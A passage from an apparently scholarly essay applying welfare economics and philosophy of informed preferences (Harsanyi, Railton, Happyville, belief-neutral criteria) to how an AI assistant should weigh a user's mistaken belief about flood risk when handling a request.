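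People's preferences may also be unreliable after they hear the facts. Suppose the residents have drunk the water for decades and can't afford to move. Johansson-Stenman suggests some will persuade themselves the risk is small, because it is unpleasant to believe they have spent years harming themselves and can't undo it. Psychologists call this *cognitive dissonance*. The residents' willingness to pay then falls again, even though their risk of cancer hasn't fallen.

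An assistant therefore can't always learn what a user would choose with a corrected belief by stating the fact and recording the answer. The standard depends on what people would choose if they believed the truth, and they may not believe it when told. A user who has just bought a house by the river has a motive to doubt the 1% figure.

### Harsanyi's true preferences

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, Harsanyi measures welfare by a person's *true preferences* rather than their *manifest preferences*. Manifest preferences show in the person's behavior and may rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to a rational choice.

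Harsanyi's definition corrects more than the belief-corrected standard does. One user might accept the 1% figure but multiply it by 60,000 and get 60 instead of 600. Another might accept the figure and do the sum correctly, but decline only because they are furious with the insurer over an old claim. Neither user has the wrong estimate of the chance of a flood, but Harsanyi would set aside both decisions in favor of the one each user would make calmly and with the right answer.

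Harsanyi combines this with a principle he calls *preference autonomy*, which holds that the ultimate criterion for what is good or bad for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. He allows that people can irrationally want things that are very bad for them, but he can make sense of this only as a conflict between what they are trying to get and their own deeper preferences. An assistant following Harsanyi could tell the user that going without cover is a bad way to protect their savings, but not that they ought to care more about their savings.

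In his later paper on informed preferences, Harsanyi applies the principle to dying patients in severe pain. Most would want to keep taking their painkillers, even at the risk of addiction. Sigmund Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi accepts each patient's considered judgment, because the patients know the facts and disagree about what matters.

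Harsanyi moves from actual to informed preferences because actual ones can be mistaken. Ng (1999), in *Utility, Informed Preference, or Happiness*, argues that the same reasoning leads past informed preferences to happiness, since people's preferences can be irrational in other ways, for example by giving too little weight to their future welfare. Harsanyi had already explained why he didn't go that far. People want actual success, love and respect, he wrote, and don't want to live in a fool's paradise even if they could never tell the difference. On this view, the user's contentment in a dry year is only part of how well things are going for them.

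### How much to correct

Telling Fred which box holds the diamond changes one belief, but Harsanyi's definition requires all the relevant facts. Fumagalli distinguishes *informed-preference* theories, which require accurate information and considered judgment but allow some gaps, from *ideal-preference* theories, which require complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. An assistant handling a single request could correct only the false belief the user has stated, correct every false belief that bears on the choice, or consider what the user would want if fully informed.

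In the flood example, the smallest correction replaces the user's 0.1% with 1%, and the user buys the cover. This correction can lead to a worse choice if the user has made another mistake. Suppose the user hasn't read the small print, which limits the payment to 24,000. With the cover, the user would pay the premium of 300 and face a 1% chance of an unpaid loss of 36,000, for an expected cost of 660. Without it, the expected cost is 600. The user was right to decline because their two errors cancelled out. An assistant that corrects only the belief about flooding would lead the user to buy the cover, raising their expected cost by 60.

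Correcting every relevant false belief avoids this. The user learns about the limit as well as the risk and declines for good reasons. A belief is relevant if it affects how well the options seem to serve the user's basic preferences. A false belief about the payment limit is relevant, but one about the year the insurer was founded is not.

What a fully informed user would choose depends on what full information includes. Someone who knew everything would know whether a flood was coming this year, and would buy the flood insurance only if it was. If the chance is 1%, this person would decline in 99 years out of 100, and no real adviser could imitate them. Harsanyi avoids this problem by letting the informed person be uncertain about the future. His informed person has a list of likely scenarios with reasonable probabilities, chosen in light of the best information available. If the best estimate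 is 1%, this person buys the insurance.

Different degrees of correction lead to more clearly different judgments when knowledge would change what someone cares about. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay 300 for a year's membership of an amateur choir. She knows the fee, the rehearsal times and how well the others sing, and she loves singing with them for its own sake. If she learned everything about choral music and heard the best choirs in the world, she would find her own choir painful to hear and would rather stay at home.

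She has no false belief to correct, so neither of the smaller corrections changes anything, and she is better off joining under both. The fully informed version of her would not join, but it would be odd to conclude from this that membership is bad for her now, when she would look forward to every rehearsal.

The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a version of the full-information theory that can avoid this result. Fumagalli explains that in *ideal adviser* accounts such as Railton's, the relevant question is what a fully informed person would want for their actual, uninformed self, which may differ from what the informed person would want for themselves. The informed singer can't bear the choir, but she knows that her actual self loves it, so she may well want her actual self to join.

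Railton's change also affects the flood example, because the adviser has to consider a user who still thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1% and might cancel the cover or resent paying for it. What is best for someone can depend on whether they keep their false belief.

### Objections to full information

Some philosophers doubt that a fully informed adviser would be any guide to a person's good. In passages that Fumagalli quotes, Don Loeb argues that the adviser would differ so much from the actual person that it is hard to see why even the adviser's wishes for that person should be relevant, and Connie Rosati argues that the person might not recognize the adviser's judgments as authoritative. The singer, for example, could reasonably ask why she should listen to someone who can no longer enjoy amateur singing.

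David Sobel thinks it is misguided to try to assess welfare from a fully informed viewpoint. One reason to agree is that having some kinds of knowledge prevents a person from gaining others. Someone who has spent years with the world's best choirs can no longer find out what it is like to be thrilled by an ordinary one, so no single person could compare the two lives from experience.

Sarch objects that if full information includes the true theory of welfare, the adviser will recommend whatever is good according to that theory, and we will have learned nothing about what welfare is.

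Railton's version answers part of this criticism. According to Fumagalli, Sobel himself grants that it avoids the implausible assumption that the informed and ordinary selves have the same interests. But Loeb and Rosati aimed their objections at the adviser too, and it is hard to see how any theory that demands complete knowledge could meet them.

Fumagalli considers ideal-preference theories untenable and defends informed-preference theories, on which information comes in degrees and the amount required can vary with the person and the choice. The objections to ideal-preference theories have much less force against this view. Looking at the flood map would change one number in a user's beliefs and leave them otherwise the same person, so they could easily accept their better-informed self's judgment about flood cover. Fanciullo worries that satisfying the preferences of one's perfectly rational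 self might leave one's actual self indifferent, or even deeply upset. That worry is also much weaker here, since the user already cares about losing 60,000.

A theory that requires less than full information has to specify where correction stops. For an assistant, a natural limit is to correct only the beliefs on which the user's derived preference depends. The user wants to decline the flood cover because they think floods are rare and the cover isn't worth its price, so the assistant may correct their beliefs about the risk and the policy. The singer's love of the choir does not depend on a belief in this way, and although more knowledge would destroy it, that would not show that it had been a mistake.

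This boundary won't settle every case. Suppose the singer loves the choir partly because she falsely believes its conductor was once famous. Her attachment may have begun with that belief but no longer depend on it, like the engineering student's interest in mathematics. The assistant would have to find out whether she would still want to join without the belief, and she may not know.

### The distance between a request and its correction

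Yudkowsky offers another way to judge when a correction has gone too far, which he calls *distance*. It covers how hard it would be to explain the corrected wish to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to that wish are. The person's actual decision is *ground zero*. At a *short distance*, they would readily agree with the corrected wish once it was explained. At a *medium distance*, they would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight. At a *long distance*, they would find it incomprehensible.

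Distance depends on the person as well as on the number of facts involved. Fred's wish for box B is a short distance from his request for box A. Most users' wish for flood cover is also at a short distance, since the explanation takes a minute. But a user who distrusts all statistical models might need months of argument before accepting the 1%, which would put the same wish at a medium distance even though only one belief is wrong. The singer's wish to leave the choir is at least at a medium distance, because she would need years of listening to reach it.

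Some people's wishes are too inconsistent for any correction to help, which Yudkowsky calls *muddle*. In one of his examples, Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet he would be indignant to find box A empty. A user who won't listen to anything about floods but would blame the assistant after one is similarly muddled. There may be no single thing this user would want.

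Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people should not go beyond what others would readily accept, because they are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of interfering. He doesn't simply apply this rule to powerful AI. If a genie explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky would not call that helping Fred. But that wish could kill, while the user without flood cover has an expected loss only 300 higher than the user with it, which is a much weaker reason to go beyond what the user would readily accept.

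Yudkowsky wanted an AI acting on the combined wishes of humanity to give less weight to the wishes of our wiser future selves the more those selves differ from us, and to discount their positive instructions faster than their warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our far wiser future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An assistant that followed this principle would need less certainty to warn a user that they may regret a choice than to arrange something whose point the user couldn't grasp. The principle is harder to apply to the flood form, because the danger comes from not buying something, and acting on the warning means spending the user's money.

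### Ex ante and ex post welfare

Ex ante and ex post welfare can be written as formulas that also give the cost of a false belief. Let u(a, s) be the utility of action a if the state of the world is s, such as a flood or a dry year. Let p be the person's own probabilities and q the evaluator's. Then:

Ex ante welfare: Wp(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Ex post welfare: Wq(a) = Σ q(s) × u(a, s)

A person who reasons soundly picks the action with the highest ex ante welfare. Call it a(p), and call the action with the highest ex post welfare a(q). By the person's own probabilities, no available action is better than a(p), so ex ante welfare can never reveal that a false belief has done any harm. For someone who reasons soundly, it always agrees with the actual-choice standard. The harm appears only when the evaluator uses q:

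Cost of the false belief = Wq(a(q)) − Wq(a(p))

In the flood example this is −300 − (−600), or 300. The cost is zero whenever p and q favor the same action.

An assistant advising the user in advance doesn't know whether a flood is coming, so it can't use the other kind of ex post welfare, welfare as it turns out. It has to use the expected version, which requires a value for q.

An evaluator can sometimes know that some beliefs are wrong without knowing which ones. Nielsen, in *Rational Overconfidence and Social Security*, describes a princess who will marry the suitor she likes best, while her father feeds the others to a dragon. The king of a neighboring country has three sons, each convinced that she will choose him. Under the *Pareto criterion*, the usual test in economics, a policy is better if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the princes' own beliefs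 are used to apply this test, the king should let all three go. But he knows that one would marry and two would die. If he instead follows ex post welfare, which is based on what actually happens to the princes, he will send exactly one, though none of them will think this makes him better off.

The king doesn't need to know whom the princess prefers, because each of the three princes believes she will marry him, and they can't all be right. Nielsen uses this reasoning to defend compulsory pension saving. When equally informed savers hold different forecasts, some will save too little, and a government can improve outcomes on average without claiming to know more than they do. An assistant with one user can't reason like this, because the user's belief about floods contradicts only the assistant's in the example. The assistant therefore needs evidence about the river before it replaces q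 with its own figure, and that is harder when nobody knows whose belief is correct.

### Happyville

Even an assistant that has the right probabilities can be wrong to choose whatever would be best for a user who shared them. *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows why with a model of a town whose drinking water is safe but whose citizens wrongly believe that it is contaminated. A benevolent director of environmental protection has to decide whether to pay for cleaning it. The town's name comes from Paul Portney's "Trouble in Happyville" (1992).

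Salanié and Treich consider two kinds of director. A *populist* maximizes welfare calculated with the citizens' beliefs, and a *paternalist* maximizes welfare calculated with his own. Their paternalist need not interfere with anyone's choice. The populist has a reason to pay for the cleanup, since the citizens think it will protect them. Salanié and Treich show that the paternalist may pay too, because he must account for how the citizens respond.

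Suppose the citizens think that drinking the uncleaned water does 500 worth of harm to a household each year. Half the households switch to bottled water because doing so takes only 200 a year in money and trouble. The other half live far from a shop and would need 700, so they keep drinking from the tap. The cleanup would convince everyone that the tap water is safe.

| Yearly value of the cleanup | Household that buys bottles | Household that drinks tap water | Average |
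|---|---|---|---|
| By the citizens' beliefs | 200 | 500 | 350 |
| By correct beliefs | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The cleanup saves some households the price of bottled water and, by the citizens' beliefs, protects the others from harm worth 500. By correct beliefs, there is no harm to prevent, so households that drink tap water gain nothing. The other households still save the 200 a year they spend on bottled water, which they will stop buying only if they think the tap water is safe. Both directors will pay for the cleanup if it costs 80 per household, but only the populist will if it costs 150.

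The paternalist would rather tell the citizens the truth. If they believed him, they would stop buying bottles and he would not need to clean the water. But Johansson-Stenman points out that people often distrust public information, that good information is expensive to provide, and that people have limited time and ability to take it in. Suppose a campaign costs 20 per household and convinces 30% of citizens. It saves an average of 30 per household, for a net gain of 10, while the cleanup costs 80 and has a net gain of 20. If the campaign convinced half of the citizens, its net gain would be 30 and it would be the better policy.

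False optimism can also make a cleanup more valuable. Suppose the water really does cause 500 worth of harm, and bottled water costs every household 200. Citizens who knew this would buy bottled water, so a cleanup would save them 200. If they wrongly thought the water was safe, they would drink it, and a cleanup would save them 500. In their 2002 paper, Salanié and Treich find that in many situations the change in policy depends on how far the public's beliefs are from the regulator's, whether or not the public overestimates the risk.

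Overestimating a risk does not always make people willing to pay too much to reduce it. Johansson-Stenman notes that people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones, so their estimates can change by less than the actual risk does. For example, if a measure cut a risk from 1% to 0.5% but the public thought it had fallen from 3% to 2.7%, they would value a reduction of 0.3 percentage points instead of the actual 0.5. A populist director could then do too little about a risk that the public overestimates.

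### Correcting one choice and leaving the belief

An assistant that changes what a user gets without changing what they believe is in the position of the paternalist in Happyville. Suppose it secretly buys the flood cover for the user who thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1%. If there is a flood, the user won't know to make a claim, so unless the assistant admits what it did, they lose both the 60,000 and the premium. If the assistant buys the cover openly, the user may cancel it as a waste of money.

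The same belief also affects other decisions. Suppose the user keeps camera equipment worth 10,000 in the cellar, where a flood would destroy it and the policy wouldn't cover the loss. Carrying it upstairs would be 20 worth of trouble. The user thinks the chance of a flood is 0.1%, so they expect the move to save only 10 and leave the equipment there. At 1%, the move would save an expected 100. If the assistant convinces the user that the chance is 1%, the user gains 300 on the insurance and 80 on the equipment. If the assistant buys the cover without changing the user's belief, and the user keeps it, they gain only the 300.

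Overestimating the risk gives a closer parallel to Happyville. Another user, whose house has only a 0.1% chance of flooding, believes the chance is 5% and asks for the same cover. The cover costs 300 and is worth only 60 by the correct figure, but refusing to buy it would leave the user worse off if the assistant can't persuade them that the risk is that low. They expect to lose 3,000 a year to floods, so without insurance they will rent flood barriers for 400 a year. Buying the cover instead leaves them 100 better off, even by the assistant's own probabilities.

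While the user still holds the false belief, an assistant applying the belief-corrected standard therefore has to compare how each response would turn out for someone with that belief. It can't simply provide what the user would choose with correct beliefs. With correct beliefs, the user would buy neither the insurance nor the barriers, for an expected cost of 60, but that outcome is available only if the user's belief changes.

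### Distress as a cost

The Happyville households that keep drinking tap water are in no danger, but they are probably frightened, and that fear reduces their welfare even when welfare is judged by correct beliefs. In *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, Johansson-Stenman (2003) argues that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than their preferences. He argues that perceived risks still matter because they cause mental suffering and because people continue to make their own choices between risks. In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food*, Johansson-Stenman (2008) likewise makes well-being depend on both objective and perceived risk.

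In *Fear Assessment* (2004), the legal scholar Matthew Adler proposes that regulators measure this cost by treating fear as they already treat minor physical complaints such as headaches and coughs. They would predict how many days of fear a policy would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price per day. To set the price, they would interview people about how much they would pay to avoid one day of fear. If each household that drinks tap water in Happyville has 30 such days a year, priced at 2 each, the cleanup is worth 60 to that household, judged by correct beliefs, instead of nothing. The average value of the cleanup rises from 100 to 130.

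This is still far below the populist's 350. Adler insists that fear is one effect on welfare among many, and that the public's perception of a risk should not determine regulation. An assistant can likewise take a user's distress into account without accepting the belief that causes it. If the assistant can't persuade the user who thinks the chance of a flood is 5%, that user's distress is another reason to buy the cover.

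True beliefs can also cause distress. In Johansson-Stenman's example, a patient who learns of a serious illness may become anxious. The user who hears that the chance of a flood is 1% might buy the cover and still worry whenever it rains. If they would pay 50 a year to be rid of the worry, informing them is worth 250 on average rather than 300. The distress could outweigh the benefit when the news is frightening and the person can't do anything about it, although many people would still want to know.

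A user whose choice is overridden also loses control of the decision. Harsanyi represented the value of a free personal choice with a positive *procedural utility*, V. If the best strategy produces an outcome worth W\* and another produces one worth W\*\*, the second is equally permissible when W\*\* + V ≥ W\*. He wanted to show that morality can leave people free to read a novel when they could be helping the poor, but the same inequality can describe the flood cover. If the user values making the decision themselves at 300 or more, overriding it does not make them better off, even if the assistant is right about the risk and nothing else goes wrong.

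Harsanyi holds that a person's own informed preferences decide how much feelings based on a falsehood should count. He presumes that those preferences would give such pleasures and displeasures less weight than ones based on the truth. This is plausible for the false security of the user without flood cover, who would be unlikely to thank an assistant for preserving that feeling at a cost of 300 a year. It is less plausible for distress, because the user who lies awake over a 5% risk that is really 0.1% loses as much sleep as they would if the risk really were 5%.

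## When it is unclear whose belief is wrong

To apply the belief-corrected standard, an evaluator must decide which beliefs are false. In the flood example, the assistant's 1% is an estimate, and the user's estimate might be better. Economists have the same problem with financial markets, where investors with conflicting forecasts trade against each other and no regulator knows the true odds. Some have therefore looked for judgments about welfare that hold no matter whose forecast is right.

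### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, start with a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about what is inside a pillow. Joe is 90% sure the filling is natural, and Bob is 90% sure it is artificial. If it is natural, Bob pays Joe $100. Otherwise, Joe pays Bob $100. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and a new one costs $50. In Brunnermeier and colleagues' slides (2012), the two men share this cost.

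Each man thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so each expects to gain:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = 55

Both want the bet, which makes it an improvement by the Pareto criterion. But the possible results look like this:

| | Natural filling | Artificial filling |
|---|---|---|
| Joe | +75 | −125 |
| Bob | −125 | +75 |
| Together | −50 | −50 |

The 100 dollars only moves from one man to the other, and the pillow is gone either way, so together they are certain to lose 50 dollars, even though their expected gains add up to 110.

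To work this out, an observer needs to know why the men are betting, but not what is in the pillow. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest asking them. If they enjoy the argument enough, it could be worth losing the pillow. If each man is betting because he expects to win, at least one of them is overconfident, though nobody can tell which.

The bet also looks bad from the libertarian view that people should be free to do what they like unless they harm others. By Joe's beliefs, he gains 55 from the bet and Bob loses 105. Bob believes the reverse, so each thinks he is costing the other more than he gains. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this an externality, the economists' term for a cost that falls on someone else, although they note in a footnote that one of the three disagrees with using the word this way.

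### The belief-neutral criterion

To turn the example into a rule, let πᵢ be person i's probabilities. A *reasonable belief* is any mixture of the parties' beliefs:

πₕ = Σ hᵢ πᵢ, where every hᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ hᵢ = 1

In the pillow bet, the mixtures cover every probability of a natural filling from 10% to 90%. Let Eₕ[uᵢ(x)] be person i's expected utility from outcome x, calculated with πₕ. If everyone's utility counts equally, x is *belief-neutral superior* to y when:

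Σ Eₕ[uᵢ(x)] ≥ Σ Eₕ[uᵢ(y)] for every mixture h, with a strict inequality for at least one

The evaluator applies the same mixture of probabilities to everyone, then repeats the comparison with every other mixture. Keeping the pillow beats the bet by 50 each time.

Adding up utilities assumes that Joe and Bob matter equally. An evaluator who cared much more about Joe would favor the bet under Joe's beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues therefore give another version that doesn't need weights. An outcome is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can be different for each belief. Under Joe's beliefs, Bob could hand Joe 55 and leave the pillow alone. Joe would do as well as he expects to do from the bet, and Bob would lose 55 instead of 105. Under Bob's beliefs, Joe could pay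 Bob 55 instead.

Some pairs of outcomes remain unranked. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow contains something poisonous, Joe thinks the chance is 10%, and getting a poisonous pillow out of circulation is worth 100. If Bob is right, the bet produces a total gain of 100. If he is wrong, it wastes a pillow worth 50. The expected total is a loss of 35 by Joe's beliefs and a gain of 85 by Bob's. The bet is worthwhile only if the chance of poison is above one in three, and Joe and Bob disagree about whether it is.

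### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

The pillow bet is a case of what the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called *spurious unanimity*, in which people prefer the same thing for conflicting reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbor. Some want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without bringing such an influx. Mongin argues that an international organization should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

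The arithmetic is simple. Suppose action a leads to outcome c if an event E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, while action b does the opposite. Then, for any person:

EU(a) − EU(b) = [P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(c′)]

Two people can disagree about whether E is likely and whether c is better than c′, yet both choose a. Someone who thinks E is likely and prefers c will choose a because both brackets are positive. Someone who thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′ will also choose a because both brackets are negative.

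People can also agree spuriously on a procedure. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment all back a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its position.

The people have conflicting reasons for their shared preference, so those reasons don't support the observer's accepting it or adopting the opposite one. Mongin therefore doesn't conclude that the observer should oppose what everyone wants.

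A user and an assistant can also agree on a choice for different reasons. Suppose the assistant favors the flood cover because it puts the flood risk at 1%, while the user, who still believes the risk is 0.1%, favors it because they mistakenly think the policy also covers burglary. The assistant could buy the cover with the user's approval and still leave them uninsured against burglary, the loss they were worried about. So even when the two agree on a request, there may be a false belief to correct.

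### The no-betting condition

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) ask why some trades seem plainly good and others do not. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. If Alice gives Bob a banana for an apple, both are better off, and neither has made a mistake, because tastes cannot be wrong. Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two in three, and Bill thinks it is one in three. The two trades are mathematically identical, but Ann's and Bill's estimates cannot both be right.

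Gilboa and colleagues therefore add a condition to the Pareto criterion. A change from y to x is an improvement in their sense only if:

1. everyone it affects prefers x to y by their own beliefs, and
2. there is at least one probability p₀ such that, if they all held it, they would all still prefer x to y.

The oil bet fails the second part, because Ann gains only if the chance is above one half and Bill only if it is below. But a trade can pass it even when the two people's beliefs differ. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make 10 million dollars if it succeeds and lose the initial million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance but can't bear the risk, so Barry puts up the million in return for half the profit. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he gains on average if it is above about 17%. Both would still want the deal if they agreed on either estimate.

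This condition is more cautious than the belief-neutral criterion. It withdraws approval from the pillow bet but doesn't rank keeping the pillow above it, since Joe and Bob would both rather bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues would disregard what the two men want because they assume the evaluator knows that somebody's belief is distorted, whereas Gilboa and colleagues assume that the people involved reason perfectly well and still disagree.

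The two papers also differ on which probabilities to consider. Gilboa and colleagues allow p₀ to be any probability, even one outside the range of the parties' beliefs. They argue that once we know somebody is wrong, we can't rule out that everybody is.

### One user and one assistant

Brunnermeier and colleagues built their criterion for groups and say it isn't designed for one person's mistakes. Their example is an investor who puts much of her wealth into one company's stock, while an observer thinks she should spread it out. Her decision is right under her beliefs but wrong under the observer's, so the criterion can't classify it. In the slides, they describe such a person as acting "against nature", and they don't count nature's gains and losses in social welfare. Similarly, if a user without flood cover loses the 60,000 in a flood, nobody else gains it.

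Applying the criterion to an assistant therefore means extending it. The simplest way is to consider every mixture of the user's and the assistant's beliefs but count only the user's welfare. One option is then better for the user than another if its expected utility is at least as high for every flood probability from 0.1% to 1%, and higher for at least one probability in that range.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to renew a flood policy at 350 and hasn't noticed that another insurer offers the same cover for 300. The table compares this request with the request to decline cover altogether.

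| Expected gain to the user | At 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 350 instead of 300 for identical cover | −50 | −50 | −50 | Worse |
| Declining cover instead of paying 300 | +240 | 0 | −300 | Unranked |

Paying the higher price is worse whether the user or the assistant is right about the river, so the assistant can point this out without claiming to know anything about floods. Declining the cover is better by the user's estimate and worse by the assistant's, so the extended criterion does not rank it against buying the cover.

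The criterion also loses much of its power when applied to individuals instead of groups. As with ex ante welfare, no option can be better than a sound reasoner's choice when judged by that person's own beliefs, and the user's beliefs are always among the mixtures. Another option can at most tie by the user's beliefs and win by the assistant's. So the extended criterion can identify oversights and bad arithmetic, but it almost never counts against a choice that follows correctly from a false belief. If the user wants the policy at 350 because they wrongly think it includes 80 worth of garden cover, they expect to gain 30 by paying the extra, so the criterion again can't rank the options, although the comparison had looked clear.

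The pillow bet could fail the criterion even though both men were reasoning soundly, because the criterion adds their results together using the same probabilities for both. This reasoning doesn't carry over to a single user, because there is no second person's result to add.

It can do more when a designer is setting a policy for many users who agree about the overall risk. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of seat belts, which fewer than 15% of American motorists would wear voluntarily, according to a survey they cite. In their model, everyone knows the average accident rate, but each driver is sure that the accidents will happen to other people. Suppose 1,000 users all accept that 10 of their houses will flood this year, but each is certain that their own won't. Without cover they will lose 600,000 in total, and covering everyone would cost 300,000. The group as a whole does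 better with cover under every mixture of its members' beliefs. This is a good reason to bring up flood cover with all 1,000 users, but it doesn't show that any particular user should buy it. A user whose house is on a hill may be right to decline.

### Breaking the tie with caution

An assistant that gets no ranking could try to combine the two estimates into one, but results from the theory of group decisions suggest this is difficult. Mongin and others proved in the 1990s that, under fairly mild assumptions, a planner who maximizes expected utility and respects every unanimous preference must adopt one person's beliefs or one person's tastes when people's beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the difficulty remains even when the planner may treat people's beliefs more flexibly.

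Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, extends the belief-neutral approach to a planner who worries that all the beliefs on offer may be wrong. The planner scores an option f as follows:

V(f) = minₚ { Eₚ[u(f)] + λ × min R(p‖q) over q in Q }

Q is the set of beliefs the planner finds plausible, and the relative entropy R(p‖q) measures how far p is from q. The planner imagines an opponent who picks the worst possible probabilities p but is penalized for straying from Q. A smaller λ lowers this penalty and makes the planner more cautious.

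Unlike the belief-neutral criterion, this score ranks every pair of options. In the flood cover example, with λ at 20,000 and Q containing only the user's estimate of 0.1%, the imaginary opponent raises the chance of a flood to about 2%. After the penalty, declining the cover counts as a loss of about 378 instead of 60. The cover costs 300 whatever happens, so this planner would buy it even on the user's own estimate, and all the more so on the assistant's.

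That settles the matter too easily. The user is risk-neutral and didn't ask for caution, which comes entirely from the planner's choice of λ. Guarding against the worst case will tend to favor insurance whenever it is available, so an assistant that resolved disagreements this way could claim to be neutral about the facts while nearly always overruling people who decline insurance.

Mudekereza's main result is that if such a planner chooses Q to be the beliefs under which the best available policy scores highest, Q will be one individual's belief, never an average. Averaging is possible if people have different tastes and some beliefs in common, but that exception doesn't apply here because the user and the assistant both work with the user's tastes.

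On the flood form, a planner with very little caution would choose the user's estimate of 0.1%, because the best option then costs about 60, compared with 300 under the assistant's estimate. This is a poor way for an assistant to decide what to believe, because the chance of a flood doesn't depend on which estimate would be better for the user.

### When neither option is ranked, should the user decide?

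Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner to leave the market alone when their criterion gives no ranking. The equivalent for an assistant is to submit the form without flood cover, as the user asked. But the criterion ranks neither declining cover nor buying it above the other, so it doesn't directly support the user's choice.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, give an example of a missing judgment that is easy to misread. Two politicians are considering a reform. In one state of the world it gives Ann 30 and costs Bob 70, and in the other it does the reverse. Both think the chance of the first state could be anything from 20% to 80%, and each calls one option at least as good as another only if that holds across the whole range. Neither will therefore call the status quo at least as good as the reform. It would be a mistake to count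 this as shared support for the reform, which leaves them 40 worse off in total in either state. Each withholds judgment because the state in which they would gain might be the likely one, and that state is different for each of them. Likewise, the lack of a judgment against declining the cover is not a reason to decline it.

It also doesn't mean that the two options are equally good. If they were, a small discount would make the cover the better option. But if the insurer cuts the price to 290, the cover is still worse by the user's estimate and better by the assistant's, because the break-even chance only falls from 0.5% to about 0.48%.

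Leaving things as they are also differs from deferring to the user. Brunnermeier and colleagues compare their criterion with a model by the economist Truman Bewley, in which a person with several beliefs changes course only if the change is better under all of them. Under Bewley's rule, a user who asks to cancel their flood cover would keep it, and a user who has never had any would stay without it.

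One reason to defer is that the user may know things the assistant doesn't. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) studies people who misjudge probabilities but know private facts that a planner doesn't, as a patient or doctor might when a guideline covers only what is on the record. A user who is too optimistic about floods in general may still know that their house has a raised floor. Mill's view that anyone who interferes with a competent adult must justify it applies here too. An assistant can't easily justify interfering with a comparison that favors its position only if its own belief is right. The user also has an interest in running their own life, whichever estimate is better.

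These considerations make deference the sensible default when it is unclear which of the two options is better. Other considerations can outweigh them, and how sure an assistant would have to be to depart from that default is a separate calculation.

Deferring to the user's decision is no reason for the assistant to keep quiet about the disagreement. An example from Mongin shows how much people can miss by not sharing what they know. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 5% of the balls are white, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 5%, because the number is even only if the other person has drawn one too. If both answer 5%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls and the number is certainly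 even, even though any weighted average of their answers is 5%.

The mistake disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and work out what they mean. A user and an assistant can do the same, and may then be able to rank the two choices. If the user looks at the assistant's evidence and raises their estimate to 0.6%, buying the cover is better at every estimate from 0.6% to 1%. If the assistant learns about a new flood wall and lowers its estimate to 0.4%, declining is better at every estimate from 0.1% to 0.4%.

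### Baseless beliefs

A critic can object that the belief-neutral criterion treats well-founded and baseless beliefs alike. Whether the user got 0.1% from a careful survey of the river or from a dream, it goes into the mixtures on the same terms as the assistant's figure, and any belief below 0.5% is enough to stop the cover from ranking higher. Likewise, if the user's 0.1% comes from the survey and the assistant has looked up the wrong address, the assistant's bad estimate is enough to prevent the option of declining the cover from ranking higher.

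Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that a planner who already knows certain beliefs are incorrect can leave them out of the set, even if somebody holds them. Suppose the user took the 0.1% from an insurer's letter that gives 1%. The assistant can drop the user's figure and consider only the estimates that competent forecasters would defend. If those run from 0.6% to 1.5%, the cover is better under all of them. If they run from 0.3% to 1.5%, the cover is better under only some of them, so it is still unranked, and the assistant has learned that its disagreement with the user was not only about the letter.

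This is a good reply as long as the assistant has grounds for excluding a belief that don't depend on its own estimate. Someone with no opinion about the river could confirm that a letter was misread, a decimal point misplaced or an address wrong. If the assistant instead excludes every belief far from 1%, only its own figure will be left, and the criterion becomes the belief-corrected standard with the assistant judging what is correct. Its own figure should have to pass the same checks as the user's.

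It is also not enough that the assistant can't explain the user's belief. The finance professor Darrell Duffie, in a discussion of policies against trades based on differences in belief, points out that people often disagree for no apparent reason. He cites a finding that 94% of university professors think they are better at their jobs than their average colleague. He also doubts that regulators could reliably tell these trades from useful ones, such as those that reduce a risk. Brunnermeier and colleagues themselves warned in an early set of slides that "one cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs".

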